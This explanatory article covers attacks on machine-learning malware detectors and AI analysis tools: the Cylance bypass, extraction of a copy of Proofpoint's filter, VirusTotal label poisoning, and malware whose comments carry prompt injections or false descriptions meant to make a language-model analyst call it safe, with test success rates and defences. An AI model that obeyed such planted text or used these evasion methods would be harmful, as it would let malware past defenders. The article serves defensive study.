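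BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal, because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The objection is reasonable, since the product also monitored memory and scripts, and a file's score doesn't show whether that monitoring would have stopped the malware once it ran. The company changed its software to check for manipulated features before scoring a file, changed the model to detect when a few features outweigh the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

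Cylance and the researchers disagreed about how well the fix worked. Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the flaw and automatically sent customers the patch on 21 July. A 7 September update to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The same month, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs had tested the latest version of CylancePROTECT at the company's request. The two statements concern different editions, so they could both be true.

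A test of the patch also can't rule out similar attacks. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight had used from working and to make a replacement harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features enough to fool the model. It noted that Cylance had made some unusual design choices so that the model could also recognise trusted programs. A monotonic classifier would have ignored the added text, but would have lacked that ability.

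Loeb (2019) pointed out in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing. Skylight did withhold the name of the game and the exact text until September.

### A copied email filter

The second case from 2019 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which scores incoming emails and blocks those that look like spam or carry malicious content. The filter wrote its scores into the email headers, technical lines that most readers never see. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and trained their own model to imitate the filter. They used this copy to learn how to write emails that would get favourable scores. According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they then used this knowledge to get past the live system.

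The researchers released their code and presented the work at the DerbyCon conference. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* is the flaw's entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws. It describes what the copied model allows an attacker to do, but not how many emails got through. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces the case from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and classifies it as an exercise rather than an incident. There is thus no public evidence that criminals used the copy.

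OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists two security advisories published by Proofpoint. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10.

Extraction was easy here because the filter included a score with every email. The researchers who copied antivirus products in 2026 had only verdicts and needed millions of scans per product. A filter's maker can make extraction harder by leaving scores out of delivered emails. Attackers could still send test emails to their own accounts and see which ones arrive, but they would learn much less from each test.

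### Broken ransomware on VirusTotal

ATLAS also classifies the poisoning of VirusTotal as a real incident by an unknown actor. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples within a short time, all containing equivalent text. AVID (2023) adds that the samples had the same compilation time and that the researchers traced them to a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Many of the altered files would not run, yet several antivirus vendors labelled them as members of the ransomware family.

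The shared text and compilation time are good evidence that the samples had a common origin, but the evidence that the samples corrupted a detector is much weaker. An early version of the entry, preserved by Hack Liberty, describes them as poisoning the models that identify the family. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a later version, describes them as poisoning the dataset that the models use. Neither version names a model whose verdicts changed. The early version credits one McAfee researcher, Christiaan Beek, and lists no published source. VirusTotal does not appear to have commented publicly.

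Whoever uploaded the files may only have been trying out the tool. Even if they meant harm, the files would probably have had little effect on an ordinary detector, because they came from a genuine sample and still contained much of its code. A variant predictor like the Charles River network would be more vulnerable, because a burst of uploads like this one could fill a family's recent history with files that no criminal ever used.

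### False labels that spread between vendors

A false label can spread even if nobody retrains a model, because antivirus companies see one another's verdicts. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

*On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company repeated the experiment for a press tour in early 2010. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the following days. After ten days, other companies' products also flagged all ten of the files that Kaspersky had falsely detected, and as many as 14 companies flagged some of them. Kaspersky gave the files to journalists so they could check the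 result.

The other ten files could have served as a control group, but the post doesn't give their results. Without those results, it's hard to tell copying from ordinary false alarms, which Kaspersky conceded probably explained some of the detections. ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a rival's critique, points out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files and that one vendor's online scanner labeled them only as suspicious.

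ESET also mentions a report that at least two products later flagged another harmless program built with the same compiler and settings. Copying labels alone would not explain why they flagged a new file. ESET suggests that some vendors may have written a general rule based on the ten false examples. If so, the false labels changed how those products classified other files, which would make this a small case of poisoning.

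Kaspersky blamed the way laboratories tested antivirus products. If a laboratory uses hundreds of thousands of files and checks only some of them, a product that correctly passes a harmless file can lose points because its competitors flagged it, and it would score better by copying their verdict. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, researchers from Kaspersky and ESET agreed on the main points and called for smaller tests with properly checked samples.

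Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar experiment. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told Krebs on Security (2015) that the company had sent a testing laboratory harmless files with small modifications and had said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later about half of all the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files, so the first seven products can't have copied a detection from it. They may have reacted to the modifications, and other products may then have copied them.

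### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files (carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals: Ex-employees*). They said engineers inserted malicious-looking code into common software and uploaded the result anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival's product that learned to flag the altered file might then also flag the original, because the two were so similar.

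Named witnesses at different companies described similar attacks, which is fairly strong evidence that somebody carried them out. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, recalled that in March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined part of a printer's software. He took about six hours to trace this to an altered copy of the software, which Microsoft had previously classified as malicious. His team then found thousands of harmless files that somebody had altered in the same way. Avast found doctored network drivers, and a former AVG executive described waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years.

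The evidence about who was responsible is much weaker. The two former employees declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers. Sharov also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies, though he was a competitor with little reason to defend it.

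Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It said its only experiment was the public one in 2010, and that it was itself a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, called the allegations false in a personal reply, *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015). Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about leaked emails, the company said they might not be genuine and repeated its denial. Nobody has publicly proved who altered the files.

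The vendors changed their practices. According to Kaspersky, leading companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to share what they knew and agree on a response. AVG added filters for such samples. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less ready to accept a competitor's verdict.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

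Attackers have a new way to influence verdicts when analysis tools use language models. A typical AI analysis tool extracts text from a suspicious file and sends it to a language model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. Nothing in the combined text proves which words came from the analyst, so an attacker could plant instructions in the file that the model follows, a technique called prompt injection. A detector made of decision trees isn't vulnerable to this because it converts a planted sentence into a few numbers.

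*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, examines malware that tries to exploit this. It covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, including four confirmed families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. FRUITSHELL, the earliest, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the script. The comment is aimed at AI tools and describes the script as harmless, with an innocent purpose that none of the code serves.

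Attackers copy such text from one another. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. That text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed criminal use.

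Other companies have found messages for AI tools from quite different authors:

- Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, a program by an unknown author that looks like an unfinished prototype.
- Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) began with a script that a customer had uploaded to Cloudflare's platform, where language models help look for abuse.
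- IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports on phishing emails that the email security company Sublime Security had intercepted.
- SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals data from Apple computers and attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.
- ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine.

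| Case | What the text is meant to do | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Make the model drop its instructions and report no malware | Failed against the models that Check Point Research tried |
| Cloudflare script | Persuade the model, with thousands of lines in several languages, that the code is safe | Mixed results in Cloudflare's later tests |
| Phishing emails | Make an email look harmless with a hidden newsletter or novel | Sublime Security did not see it work |
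| Gaslight | Make the model abandon the analysis, using 38 fake system messages | SentinelLABS reports no test |
| GuardBreaker | Make the model refuse to continue, using a request for dangerous help | ESET reports an attempt, no success |

These cases are good evidence that some attackers expect a language model to read their files. None of them shows that a tool in real use gave a wrong verdict because of the text. VirusTotal's scanning engines didn't detect Gaslight for at least a month, but the messages probably had little to do with that, since conventional scanners don't follow instructions.

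Summaries of such cases can overstate the attacks' success. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, presents it as established that Gaslight manipulated AI tools and that this enabled data theft. Counting successful attacks from entries like this one would give too high a number. PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, by contrast, reports that Skynet's message did not work in tests.

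The number of samples also doesn't show how common the technique is. Talos finds its samples by searching file metadata for traces of AI, including text of this kind, so the 84 samples are not a share of any known total. Unit 42's count of AI-related malware doesn't show how common the technique is because it covered many other uses of AI.

### How often the text works in tests

Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The average technique probably did worse. The 35% is a share of model runs and doesn't measure the chance of infecting a computer that has other protection.

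Repeating the analysis helps only if the model's errors vary between runs. Suppose a tool runs the model three times and holds the file if any run finds malware. If each run has an independent 35% chance of missing the malware, all three miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the text misleads the model every time on 35% of files and never on the rest, three runs are no better than one. Using several different models is safer, provided the same text doesn't mislead them all.

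In a larger experiment, Cloudflare inserted comments claiming that the code was safe into 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven models with 18,400 requests. The models detected 67% of the scripts on average without the comments. Detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter, which suggests that the models treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

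File size probably explains part of this pattern. Comments make up a smaller share of larger files, and Cloudflare found that file size affected detection more than the comments did. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, where a few malicious lines are easy to miss among ordinary library code. Comparing results by number of comments is more reliable, because every version starts from the same 100 scripts. Adding just 20 comments lowered one of the cheaper models' detection rate from 90% to 67%. For one of the most capable models, small numbers of comments hardly changed the detection rate, and 1,000 comments raised it from 67% to 76%.

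Another independent test suggests that direct instructions are a weaker attack than false claims about the file. In *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), direct instructions changed none of one model's 35 correct verdicts, while a false description of the malware as legitimate software changed 30. When the prompt told the model to verify such claims, the false description still changed 15. Two other models usually kept their verdicts but rated the files as less severe or expressed less confidence.

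### Treating the text as evidence

A message can influence a model only if the model can read it, so defenders can search for it too. Fetterman argues that the technique is therefore always detectable. Few harmless programs contain instructions on how an AI should classify them, so such a message is a strong reason for suspicion. The copied FRUITSHELL comment is especially easy to detect, because a single YARA rule for it would match all ten scripts that contain it, even though they are not variants of one another.

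An author can reword a message in seconds, so such a rule might soon stop working. Fetterman's argument is also weaker for false descriptions. Software normally contains text about its maker and purpose, and a search for messages addressed to AI would not distinguish a false description from a true one.

Fetterman mainly recommends building tools that always treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The simplest way is to put markers around the file's contents and tell the model that everything between them is data. However, attackers can imitate markers. Gaslight's fake messages copy the format that an analysis tool might use, so a model could mistake them for messages from the tool. Random markers, different for every file, would be harder to forge. But the model would still process everything as one sequence, and ESET argues that current models have no dependable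 boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

A stricter design keeps the raw text away from the model that classifies the file. A conventional program extracts facts about the file, such as the functions it calls and the addresses it contacts in a sandbox, and passes only those to the model. For FRUITSHELL, the model would receive the fact that the script opens a connection for remote control, but not the comment. SentinelLABS advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. The drawback is that the model also loses text that is often useful evidence, such as a ransom note. A tool could report such text separately to a human analyst.

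False descriptions need a different check because they contain no instructions that the tool could ignore. Choi and colleagues recommend separating verified facts from claims that an attacker controls. If a file's description names a well-known company as its source, the tool can check whether the file carries that company's digital signature. Attackers sometimes steal or buy signatures, but that takes more effort than writing a false description.

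A tool also needs a rule for when the model gives no answer. GuardBreaker's comment helps the attacker only if the scanner lets a file through after the model refuses to analyse it. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports ESET's advice that no single model should decide whether code is safe and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), ESET's Juraj Janosik adds that older layers such as sandboxes and reputation checks can be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model. ESET sells such layers, but its argument is sound here because a comment in a script doesn't affect what a sandbox records when the script runs. If the scanner sent every refused file to a sandbox, GuardBreaker's comment would cause the script to be inspected more closely.
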